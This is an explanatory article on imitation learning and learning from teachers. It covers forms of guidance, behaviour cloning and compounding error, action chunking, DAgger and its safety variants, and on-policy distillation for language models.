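# Learning from advice, demonstrations and imitation: how artificial agents learn from teachers

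## What forms can guidance take, and how do they differ?

An artificial agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts on them and observes the result. It can learn to act well by trial and error or from a teacher, which can be a person, another program or an AI model that knows something about the task. Researchers use all these kinds of teachers to train robots, game-playing programs and language models, and they often combine teaching with trial and error. The agent is called the learner or student. A teacher that performs the task for the learner to copy is called an expert or demonstrator, and a teacher that answers requests for help is called a mentor.

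### A robot in a warehouse

Suppose a robot has to carry parcels from a loading dock to the right shelf. At each step, its *state* consists of its position, the parcel it holds, the parcel's destination, and the locations of people and other robots. It picks an *action*, such as moving forward a metre, turning, lifting a parcel or setting it down. The action changes the state, sometimes unpredictably because wheels slip. The robot may also receive a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened, such as +10 for a parcel on the right shelf or −5 for a collision. The number of steps in the task is the *horizon*, written H.

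The robot's *policy*, π, gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. One policy is better than another if it earns more reward on average over the whole task:

J(π) = expected value of r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H)

Many researchers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that a prompt delivery counts for more. This set-up is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot learns by trial and error. It acts, collects rewards, and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to high total rewards.

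One reason to use a teacher is that rewards are hard to design. A bonus for deliveries leaves out crushed boxes, blocked fire exits and startled staff, and the designer has to think of each of these in advance and give it a weight. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, name this difficulty and add that exploration is slow and can be dangerous. If a delivery takes 20 correct actions in a row, with four options each time and only one sequence that works, a robot acting at random will succeed about once in a trillion attempts. Until its first success, it has no +10 reward to learn from.

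Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that people can often show what they could not program. A forklift driver, for example, can demonstrate a task without knowing what a reward function is. Teaching also helps where a decent policy already exists in another form. In *Agents Teaching Agents*, Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues (2020) give the example of rule-based medical treatment, where a learning system cannot try treatments at random on patients but could start from the older rules.

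### The forms of guidance

The vocabulary of the field is loose, and two surveys have tried to tighten it. Najar and Chetouani define *advice* as teaching signals that a teacher can communicate "without executing the task". Da Silva and colleagues define *instruction* as any information that a teacher communicates in order to speed up learning, provided that it

- is specific to the task at hand,
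- is something the learner can interpret and absorb,
- arrives during training, and
- does not depend on detailed knowledge of the learner's internals.

Neither definition contains the other. A recorded delivery is an instruction but not advice, because the teacher had to carry the parcel. A rulebook that the robot receives before training begins is advice but not an instruction. Copying one robot's memory into another is not an instruction either, because it requires access to the robots' internals.

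The table sets out seven common forms. They overlap in practice: a mentor's answer may well be a suggested action.

| Form | What the teacher must be able to do | What information it carries | Who usually starts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Perform the task, or steer the robot through it | A sequence of states and the actions taken in them | Teacher, often before training | Skill, recording equipment and unbroken attention |
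| Correction of the learner's attempt | Spot a mistake and supply something better | A better action, or stretch of behaviour, for a situation the learner reached | Teacher, after the learner acts | Watching the learner; an interface for specifying the fix |
| Suggested action | Know a good next action, in time to be useful | One action, or a shortlist, for one state | Either | Constant readiness; a shared vocabulary of actions |
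| Evaluative feedback | Judge behaviour, without being able to produce it | A score or ranking of what the learner did | Either | Little per judgement, but the learner must still search for good actions |
| Instruction in words | Put a rule, plan or goal into language | Guidance that may cover many states at once | Teacher | Expertise to phrase it well; a learner that can connect words to states and actions |
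| Answer to a request for help | Be reachable and understand the question | Whatever the learner asked for, where it asked | Learner | Interruptions, so designers often set a budget of questions |
| Output of another model | Produce responses or probabilities on demand | An example response, or a probability for every option | The training program | Computing power, and access to the teacher model |

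Najar and Chetouani order the forms of human guidance by how much they leave the learner to find out for itself. Suppose a robot reaches a junction with four exits and takes the wrong one. If the teacher says only "wrong", the robot still has three exits to try, whereas "wrong, go left" tells it which one to take. A demonstration shows it the right exit at every junction on the route, and the teacher controls the robot during the demonstration.

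More informative guidance usually takes more work from the teacher, though not always. A general rule such as "give way to people carrying loads" takes seconds to say and applies all day, but the person writing it for a robot needs some idea of what the robot's sensors can detect. Speech suits a teacher who cannot physically do the task. Demonstrations work better for fast-moving tasks, where a spoken instruction may arrive too late.

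Human teachers also use forms of guidance in ways the designers did not intend. Najar and Chetouani describe experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal in which people could only reward or punish a learner's past actions. The participants also used rewards to hint at what the learner should do next, but the learning algorithm treated these as rewards for what it had just done. Learning improved markedly once participants had a separate channel for guidance. A form that looks easy to use can therefore take more effort overall if it leaves teachers unable to express what they want to say.

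Whether the teacher or the learner starts the exchange affects which behaviour gets judged and who has to notice a problem. In the warehouse, a supervisor who volunteers comments will mostly mention very good or very bad deliveries, whereas one whom the robot asks after every tenth delivery will judge ordinary ones too. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat *proactive* and *reactive* feedback as different kinds of data, and note that silence from someone who was free to comment may mean approval. Proactive feedback requires the teacher to keep watching, while reactive feedback relies on the learner to recognise when it needs help.

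No form of guidance works best in every task. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six types of feedback in ten simulated environments, which included walking robots, a robot arm and highway driving. They used each type to train a model that predicts reward, and then trained agents on the predictions. Descriptions of good and bad kinds of situation generally did best, but demonstrations did better in one swimming task. The comparison favored descriptions, though, because a program generated all the feedback and built each description by averaging the true reward over a cluster of similar states and actions. Few human teachers could do that, and the experiment did not measure human effort.

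### Language models as imitators

A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. The policy is the model's probability distribution over next tokens, and a 500-token answer has a horizon of 500.

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers collect prompts with good example responses and adjust the model so that those responses become more probable. For a prompt x and an example response y of n tokens, training minimises

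L = −[ log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

If the model gives the expert's next token a probability of 0.1, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5, it adds about 0.7. The loss does not measure whether the response is true or useful. Each term scores the model's prediction of the expert's action in a state that the expert reached. Roboticists call learning a policy this way *behaviour cloning*, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the same name for SFT. Behaviour cloning is the simplest kind of *imitation learning*, which means learning a policy from demonstrations without being given a reward.

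This kind of copying is good at teaching the form of a task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, describes a search agent that needed supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first because, without it, the agent produced no well-formed attempts for reinforcement learning to grade. According to the same account, imitation can teach whatever someone can demonstrate, but not tasks where people can only judge the results, and an imitator can at best equal its demonstrator. This last claim is a fair rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, agree that imitation does not generally aim to beat the expert, but they also review methods that add other mechanisms to improve on flawed demonstrations.

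When the teacher is itself a model, it can supply the probability it gives each possible answer as well as the answer it chooses. *Distillation* means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis illustrate the difference between this and ordinary imitation with a vehicle at a crossroads. An ordinary imitator receives a "hard label", such as "turn right". A distilled student can receive a "soft label", such as an 80% probability of turning right and 20% of turning left, and learns to match both numbers. A learner could estimate the same proportions from hard labels if it saw the expert at that crossroads hundreds of times. In long texts, the same state almost never recurs, so the learner needs soft labels to get these proportions.

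Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name, and showed why the small probabilities matter. A network that recognises a picture of a BMW may think it very unlikely to be a garbage truck, and far less likely still to be a carrot. Those two tiny numbers hold information about how the network generalises. To make them large enough to learn from, the method computes the probabilities at a raised "temperature" T:

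qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the network's raw score for option i. With scores of 5, 2 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are roughly 95%, 5% and 1%. At T = 5 they are 52%, 29% and 19%, so the order is the same but the two lower-scoring options now have substantial probability.

Hinton and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller network trained normally made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened outputs, it made only 74 errors. They also removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted one setting, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. This was an early hint that a student can learn things from its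 teacher that its training data do not visibly contain.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) compares several ways that developers now distil language models. The student can train on responses the teacher wrote. This is SFT with a machine as the demonstrator, and it requires only the teacher's text. The student can also learn to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which requires access to those probabilities. Both methods are *off-policy* if the text comes from the teacher or another outside source. In *on-policy* distillation, the student writes the text, mistakes included, and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token.

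The idea of teaching machines is old, but using other machines as the teachers is recent. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that one might teach a machine much as one teaches a child. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) described the "advice taker" of 1959, a program not yet built that people would be able to improve "merely by making statements to it". McCarthy held that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. Hayes-Roth and co-workers built the first working advice-taking system, which played cards using rules that people wrote for it in the programming language LISP. An early success in learning from demonstration came in 1988 with ALVINN, a neural network at Carnegie Mellon University that learned to steer a vehicle from camera images with only five units in its hidden layer. By 2016, the Go program AlphaGo was learning first from records of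 human play and then improving by other means. Distillation began as a way to shrink large models for everyday use, and Song and Zheng's survey now covers students that learn from several specialist teachers, or from a copy of themselves that has seen the solution.

### What every guided learner has to settle

With any form of guidance, the learner (or its designer) has to decide what to learn from it. Suppose a driver demonstrating a delivery swerves round a puddle. The robot could copy the swerve, learn to avoid puddles, or ignore the episode. Osa and colleagues warn that recordings routinely include movements that the learner shouldn't imitate. Advice can be ambiguous too. If a teacher says "turn left" at a blocked aisle, the learner has to infer whether the advice applies to this junction, to all blocked aisles, or only to today.

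Guidance can also come from one teacher or several. According to Osa and colleagues, many imitation methods assume a single expert. If one driver passes a pillar on the left and another passes it on the right, a robot that averages their steering will hit the pillar.

Timing matters because attention and communication are limited. Demonstrations at the start of training are convenient, but Da Silva and colleagues observe that they may cover situations the learner would have handled anyway. Asking only when unsure uses less of both, but it requires the learner to estimate how unsure it should be, which is often hard.

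Finally, methods differ in how far the learner trusts the guidance. Even a well-meaning teacher may have a worse policy than the learner in some states, and a hacked teacher may intend harm. Da Silva and colleagues found in 2020 that most methods for teaching between agents assumed every instruction was reliable. Behaviour cloning relies on the teacher most, since the learner has no reward against which to check what it copies. Even with an excellent expert, small copying errors can compound until the learner reaches a state the expert never visited.

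## Why does copying an expert's actions sometimes fail?

Behaviour cloning treats copying as a prediction problem. For the warehouse robot, it works like this:

1. A driver completes n deliveries while the robot's sensors record the state and the driver's action at each of the H steps.
2. The developers cut the recordings into n × H pairs, each with one state and the action the driver took in it.
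3. They choose a family of candidate policies, usually a neural network with adjustable weights.
4. They adjust the weights to minimise a *loss*, which measures disagreement with the driver.
5. The robot runs the finished policy by itself.

The simplest loss is the share of recorded steps at which the policy picks a different action from the driver. This share is awkward to minimise because it changes in jumps as the weights change, so when the set of actions is fixed, developers usually minimise the logarithmic loss instead, which sums −log π(a | s) over the recorded steps. This is the same loss used in supervised fine-tuning, with the driver's actions in place of tokens. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, developers commonly use the squared difference between the predicted action and the driver's.

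Step 4 scores the policy only in states the driver reached, but in step 5 the robot's own actions determine which states come next. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same source. Ross and Bagnell (2010) point out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that imitation breaks this assumption.

### ALVINN and the missing mistakes

The driving network ALVINN ran into this problem early. It used a camera and a laser range finder and at first learned from simulated pictures of roads (Pomerleau, *ALVINN*, 1988). The project later switched to real driving, and *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that the network could learn to control a converted Chevrolet van in under five minutes by watching a person drive.

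A competent driver keeps the van near the middle of the lane, so the recordings used to train ALVINN contained hardly any examples of the driver steering back after drifting towards the verge. The network would need those examples to recover from its first mistake. ALVINN's developers solved this by shifting and rotating the camera images in software to make the van appear off-centre, then calculating the steering that would bring it back. This works on a road because simple geometry gives the right correction, but most tasks have no such formula.

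### How small errors compound

Suppose a delivery takes 100 steps and the robot's policy picks a wrong action 1% of the time when tested on states the driver visits. How much a wrong action harms the delivery depends on what happens after it.

In the worst case, the robot never recovers. Its first slip wedges it between two shelves, no recording covers that situation, and every later action is wrong too. The probability that it is still on track after t steps is 0.99ᵗ, so the expected number of wrong steps is

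(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

If the robot recovers from each slip at once, every step has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the expected number of wrong steps in 100 is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The loss on the driver's recordings can be the same whether or not the robot recovers this way.

For a general error rate ε, the chance that the robot has slipped by step t is at most tε. Without recovery, the expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

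ε + 2ε + … + Hε = εH(H + 1)/2

which is roughly half of εH². At an error rate of 0.1%, a 100-step delivery has about 4.9 wrong steps on average and a 200-step delivery about 18.8, nearly four times as many. With immediate recovery, doubling the length merely doubles the number, from 0.1 to 0.2.

This growth is called *compounding error*. Ross and Bagnell proved a bound of the same quadratic form on the learner's *regret*, here meaning how much less total reward it earns than the expert. They also proposed training methods in which the learner gradually takes over from the expert across several rounds of practice.

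### Why longer tasks may not need more demonstrations

The quadratic bound encouraged researchers to look for alternatives to pure cloning in long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can do much better than the bound suggests.

The older argument has two steps. With n demonstrations and a family of |Π| candidate policies, the error rate ε falls to roughly log|Π| / n. Multiplying this by the worst-case amplification gives a regret of about

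H² log|Π| / n

so a task twice as long would need four times as many demonstrations. Neither step is careless. The amplification, for instance, really can happen in a task with only three states. But the argument counts errors one step at a time.

Foster and colleagues counted whole runs instead. Let p be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's at least once during a run. A run with no difference earns the same reward as the expert's, and a run with a difference loses at most R, the largest total reward available, so the regret is at most R × p. If the expert is *deterministic*, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state, p is the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions, because they pass through the same states until they first disagree. A learner with a low p on the expert's runs therefore has an equally low p on its own.

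It remains to see how quickly demonstrations bring p down. Take a candidate policy that would differ from the expert in 5% of runs. The chance that it agrees with 100 separate demonstrations from start to finish is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and this is true whether the runs last 100 steps or 10,000. Foster and colleagues proved a general version for cloning with the logarithmic loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

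regret ≤ 8R log(2|Π| / δ) / n

The number of demonstrations needed depends on the maximum total reward R, not directly on the horizon H. If R is fixed, as with a single bonus for a finished delivery, a longer task needs no more demonstrations. If the robot can earn up to one point at every step, then R = H and the number of demonstrations grows in proportion to the horizon, not to its square.

This is consistent with the 37 wrong steps. A robot with an independent 1% chance of error at each step makes at least one mistake in 63% of its 100-step runs. Its policy would match every action in five full demonstrations less than 1% of the time, so training would normally rule it out if the policy family contains a better one.

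The most important assumption in this result is that the learner can represent the expert's policy. A robot cannot do so if its camera misses something that the driver was reacting to. If the best policy the learner can represent still errs at a fraction ε of steps, more data cannot remove the error, and the regret can again reach R × H × ε. When each step can earn one point, R = H and the regret can reach εH², which is the same quadratic growth as before.

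The result also assumes that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows with H, and the amount of data needed again grows quadratically with H when rewards arrive at every step. The third condition is that the expert is deterministic. When the expert's choices are partly random, regret falls with 1/√n instead of 1/n, and the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of H. This growth becomes linear again if no single action changes the expected total reward by much. Human writing is partly random in this sense, so the slower rate applies to language models.

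Under the same assumptions, Foster and colleagues proved that no method can improve on the linear growth for every family of policies, even if the learner can question the expert during training. They also tested the theory on a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, with rewards rescaled so that long and short runs had the same range. Regret did not rise significantly with the horizon in either. It did rise in a task of closing nested brackets in the right order, where longer strings require a more complex expert. In all these experiments the expert was a neural network and the imitator had the same architecture, so the imitator could represent the expert's policy, which is not guaranteed when the teacher is human.

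### Continuous actions

Counting disagreements makes sense when the choices are "left" and "right", but not when the action is a steering angle, because 12.00 degrees and 12.01 degrees are different actions. Any realistic learner will then differ from the expert in every run, so p is 1 and the bound R × p is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of a learner that sees n exact examples of a smooth function. It can reduce its average error to about 1/n and still almost never predict the exact value. Rounding the angles to a fixed set of values does not solve the problem in general, because the rounding errors can compound.

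Simchowitz and colleagues proved that there are continuous tasks in which the learner's error in operation is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ times the error it could achieve on the expert's data, where H is the number of steps, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The tasks look easy because they are *stable*, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away exponentially, both when nobody is steering and when the expert is. The result covers every smooth, deterministic policy that reacts only to the present state, even with a fixed amount of random noise added. It holds for any way of learning such a policy from demonstrations alone, even if the learner knows the reward.

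The core of the proof is a pair of systems that produce identical demonstrations but need opposite corrections. With one of the parameter values that Simchowitz and colleagues allow, the arithmetic is simple. Let x be the robot's sideways distance from its path. The demonstrations that could separate the two systems all have x = 0, so they contain no information about how the expert would respond to a displacement. Suppose the robot copies the expert on the path and responds to a displacement with a correction of a × x. At each step, x then becomes

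- (1.2 + a) × x in system 1,
- (−0.95 + a) × x in system 2.

The expert for system 1 uses a = −1.2 and the expert for system 2 uses a = 0.95, so each cancels a displacement in one step. The learner must choose a without knowing which system it is in. To stop the displacement from growing, a must lie between −2.2 and −0.2 in system 1 and between −0.05 and 1.95 in system 2, and no value satisfies both. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes the displacement grow by 7.5% per step in either system, so an error of 1 millimetre becomes about 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

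System 1 counts as stable even though it multiplies displacements by 1.2, because when no actions are applied, a second direction of motion pulls x back. The expert's actions on the path cancel that pull, and a faithful copy cancels it too. The full proof adds a region where the learner must estimate a curved function from examples, which guarantees a small initial error for the system to magnify.

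In simulations of this construction, the cloned policy controlled the system worse as training went on, even though its loss on held-out demonstrations improved. Random actions led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies because the system damps random pushes but not a consistently wrong correction. The theorem shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are.

Ordinary cloning can avoid exponential growth in error if the expert's states are spread widely enough around the usual path, because the data then show the learner how the expert handles displacements. A richer policy can also help. For example, a robot that applied a = −1.2 on odd steps and a = 0.95 on even steps would apply the right correction within two steps in either system. Simchowitz and colleagues describe similar methods that use randomness or abrupt changes in the response. In their simulations, *diffusion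 policies*, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise, did better than standard cloning, and predicting several actions at once improved them further.

But if the system is unstable when nobody is steering, changing the policy is not enough. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that in such systems, if the state has enough dimensions, the error of any policy learned only from the expert's demonstrations can grow as 2ᴴ.

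### Predicting several actions at once

In *action chunking*, the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation, and the robot executes some or all of them before the next observation. Executing actions without checking the sensors in between is called *open-loop* execution. Many robot-learning systems now work this way, some for half a second to a second at a time. Their success is puzzling because a robot that observes less often should be slower to detect its mistakes.

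Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain this by stability. In the example of the two systems, the displacement grows because the robot keeps responding to it wrongly. During a chunk the robot does not respond at all, so in a stable system the error has time to shrink. They proved that with long enough chunks, the squared error in operation stays within a constant factor of the squared error on demonstrations, however long the task. The chunks can be fairly short, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system.

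The proof applies to systems that are stable without steering. Robot arms often meet this condition, because a low-level controller moves the hand to each commanded position and holds it there. Chunking ruined the performance of a simulated running robot that had no such controller. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, performance depended much more on how many actions the robot executed in a row than on how many it predicted. This fits the explanation, because predicting a long sequence doesn't by itself interrupt the bad corrections.

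For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random disturbances to the expert's actions as they are executed, while recording the actions the expert intended. The recordings then include small deviations and the correct responses to them, much as ALVINN's altered images did. Training on a mix of these recordings and undisturbed demonstrations prevents errors from growing exponentially, provided that the expert's own control is stable and the system responds smoothly. In simulated running tasks, this did about as well as DAgger, a method in which the expert labels states the learner has reached.

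Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that chunking helps mainly by compensating for a robot's lack of memory, rather than by reducing compounding error. Human demonstrators act on what they remember, such as how long they have been lining up a part, whereas most robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames. A person may pause for a second before inserting a table leg. A robot that copies this pause cannot tell from two frames how long it has been waiting, so it may hover over the hole indefinitely. Executing a long chunk of actions can carry it through the pause to the insertion.

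To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained policies with two frames of input on four simulated tasks and varied how many actions the robot executed before looking again. With human demonstrations, a medium number worked best. With demonstrations from experts that used no memory beyond those two frames, the robot succeeded most often when it looked again after every action or nearly every one. When they added hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements to the scripted expert in the furniture-assembly task, a medium number worked best again.

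They also gave the policies a longer memory. In the furniture task, with 1,000 demonstrations, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success, against 90.6% for the best two-frame policy, which executed six. On a real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, the success rates were:

| Frames seen | 2 actions at a time | 4 actions at a time | 8 actions at a time |
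|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the gap between the best short-memory setting (75%) and the best longer-memory setting (90%) could be chance. The reversal of the trend is more convincing, because it also appeared in the simulations and in a second real task. The drop at 12 frames fits a pattern in which longer inputs require more data. Longer inputs also increase the risk of causal confusion, where a learner relies on misleading cues.

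Zhang and colleagues found that long open-loop execution helped even when the expert was deterministic and needed no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons why this conflicts with their own findings. The earlier experiment used few demonstrations, and its expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, so keeping only the successful runs may have made the data depend on history. Their own results fit the first reason. With 100 demonstrations from a memoryless expert, executing four actions at a time worked best, as the compounding-error account predicts. With 200 or more, that advantage largely disappeared.

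In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) independently reached a compatible conclusion. They attribute the benefit of chunking partly to better copying of experts whose actions depend on history and partly to reduced compounding error. They also matched the performance of chunking without using it, both in simulation and on real robots. Chunking therefore seems to compensate for too few demonstrations in some settings and too short a memory in others.

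## What is gained when the teacher corrects the learner's own attempts?

Behaviour cloning gives the learner no examples in the states that its own mistakes lead to. One remedy is to let the learner act, record the states it reaches, and ask the expert what to do in them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

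### How DAgger works

1. The expert performs the task several times while the system records states and actions.
2. The developers train a policy on these recordings, as in behaviour cloning.
3. The learner performs the task with this policy, mistakes included, and the system records every state it reaches.
4. The expert labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
5. The developers add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
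6. They repeat steps 3 to 5 for a set number of rounds and keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

Suppose the warehouse robot drifts towards a shelf in its first solo run. In step 4, the driver labels the states where it drifted "steer left", so the next policy is trained on examples of how to get back on course.

Keeping the old data in step 5 stops the learner from forgetting earlier lessons as it fixes its latest mistakes. It also makes a proof possible. Ross and colleagues treat each round as a new test and show that, for suitable losses, training on all the data so far does nearly as well on average as the best single policy chosen in hindsight. At least one of the policies must therefore do well on the states it visits itself.

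The expert can also share control during step 3, because early policies make many errors that lead to states later policies never reach. Ross and colleagues found that giving the learner full control from the second round often worked best in practice. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing game with a human expert and in Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

### What one wrong action can cost

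DAgger's guarantee depends on *recoverability*. Let u be the most that one wrong action by the learner can add to the total cost of the task if the expert controls everything afterwards. If the robot enters the wrong aisle and the driver needs three steps to get back, u is about 3. If it drops a crate of glasses at the start, no later driving helps, and u can be as large as the horizon H.

Let ε be the share of steps at which the learner disagrees with the expert *in the states the learner visits*. When each step costs at most one point, Ross and colleagues prove that

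regret ≤ u × H × ε

The proof starts with a run controlled entirely by the learner and replaces the learner with the expert one step at a time, beginning with the last step. Each replacement changes the expected cost by at most u times the chance that the learner and expert disagree at that step. Adding up these changes over the H steps gives the bound. The full theorem for DAgger adds a constant and requires a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to u × H.

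With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 3 when u is 3 and 100 when u is 100. A bound of 100 equals H²ε, the worst-case figure for cloning, so in that case DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) illustrates this with three small tasks in which one state has no penalty and every other state has a penalty of one point per step. The expert can return to the penalty-free state in one step in the first task and in k steps in the second, but never in the third. Cloning can have quadratic error even in the first task, because a clone that never left the penalty-free state in training may not have learned how to return to it. DAgger's error grows as kHε in the second task. In the third, every method's error can reach H²ε.

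These comparisons use the older, pessimistic analysis of cloning, which Foster and colleagues improved on for learners that can represent a deterministic expert's policy. Interaction can help more when this condition does not hold. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, cite recent proofs that training on the student's own output has a statistical advantage when the student cannot represent the teacher or the teacher's guidance is noisy. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that a version of DAgger in which the expert labels whole runs needs no more data than cloning, even without recoverability.

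### Who holds the controls

Correcting the learner's own attempts may not require more data, but the expert has to be present throughout training. Twenty rounds of 50 deliveries, at 100 steps each, require 100,000 labels. Supplying that many is easy for a planning program but laborious for a person.

People also label badly when the machine does not respond to them. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that a driver who turns the wheel while the learner steers will feel something like a delay in the controls, which is likely to make the labels worse. Sharing control this way is also less safe, because the competent driver is not fully in charge. In their human-gated version, the learner drives until the person decides to take over, who then drives without interference until the car is safe again. The new training examples come from these takeovers. This method did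 better than both DAgger and cloning in simulated and real driving tests, but the person still has to watch the whole time and react quickly enough.

Other variants use a rule to decide whether the learner or the expert acts. SafeDAgger lets the learner act only if its action is close to the expert's. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) argue that a fixed limit on the difference between the two actions is too loose beside a wall and too strict in open space. They add a second condition based on the learner's uncertainty. They train several neural networks on the same task and use the spread of their outputs to measure how unfamiliar the state is. If ten networks all output steering angles between 4 and 6 degrees, uncertainty is low, but if the angles range from −30 to 25 degrees, the expert takes over.

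In tests on a simulated running robot, the doubt rule alone produced better policies than the difference rule alone for the same loss of safety, and combining them made training even safer. The method assumes that experts stay well away from danger, so unfamiliar states are more likely to be dangerous. In a warehouse, it would also hand control to the driver in an empty, harmless hall missing from the recordings.

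EnsembleDAgger reduces crashes more than it reduces the expert's work, since the expert either acts or supplies an action for comparison at every step. SafeDAgger saves some of this effort by training another network to predict when the learner will disagree with the expert. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) requests help in novel or risky states and keeps the expert's workload within a set limit.

Counting labels does not measure every advantage of human correction. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022) note in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* that people who could not demonstrate a task well may still be able to correct a robot's attempt. But these teachers can be inconsistent and make mistakes, and they have to keep adjusting as the robot's behaviour changes.

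### Teaching a language model on its own text

A language model can correct more attempts than any human teacher could. In on-policy distillation, the teacher model computes its own probability for every token in the student's text in a single pass. DAgger, Ross and colleagues' algorithm, was an inspiration for *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 account by the AI company Thinking Machines of how to train models this way. Unlike DAgger, on-policy distillation usually discards old attempts and trains on fresh ones.

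The student learns to minimise the *reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. If the student gives token v the probability p(v) and the teacher gives it q(v), the divergence at one position is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) × log[p(v) / q(v)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a student is answering "What is 15% of 80?" and has reached the point where it must write the number. With invented probabilities:

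| Next token | Student, p | Teacher, q | p × log(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.36 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.28 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.08 |

Most of the total comes from the probability that the student puts on "15", which is unlikely under the teacher. The *forward* KL divergence swaps p and q, so it puts more weight on tokens that are likely under the teacher but unlikely under the student. Fine-tuning on text sampled from the teacher minimises the forward version.

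A common shortcut is to score only the token that the student wrote. Its reward is log q − log p, which is −1.95 for "15" and +1.39 for "12". The reward averages −1.08 over many samples, and raising this average lowers the divergence. In Thinking Machines' version, each token's reward does not depend on the tokens after it.

In one of its examples, a small student model answers a question about ice cubes in a frying pan with pure arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. The tokens that begin the mistaken lines of reasoning receive large penalties. The wrong final answer receives almost no penalty, because it is predictable from the text before it. The scores can therefore locate a mistake within a long answer, which a single score for the final answer cannot do. But they measure how likely the teacher was to write each token, not whether it is true.

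The best-known results date from 2025. Thinking Machines cites the Qwen team's technical report on its Qwen3 models, which gives scores on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. A student that had already learned from teacher-written answers scored 55.0%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one processor running for an hour). On-policy distillation, starting from the same student, reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

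Thinking Machines then tried a similar method. A student fine-tuned on 400,000 prompts with model-written answers scored 60%, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with more fine-tuning would have taken 9 times as much computing if the teacher's answers already existed and 30 times as much if the teacher had to generate them. Both estimates assume that fine-tuning would reach 70% at about two million prompts, which the company extrapolated but did not test.

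The saving over reinforcement learning also depends on having a good teacher, which someone must first produce. In another test, Thinking Machines trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, then distilled it back into the original model. The student matched the teacher with 50 to 100 times less computing than reinforcement learning had used. The company suggests that most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into searching for good strategies, and that a student can copy the final strategy without repeating the search.

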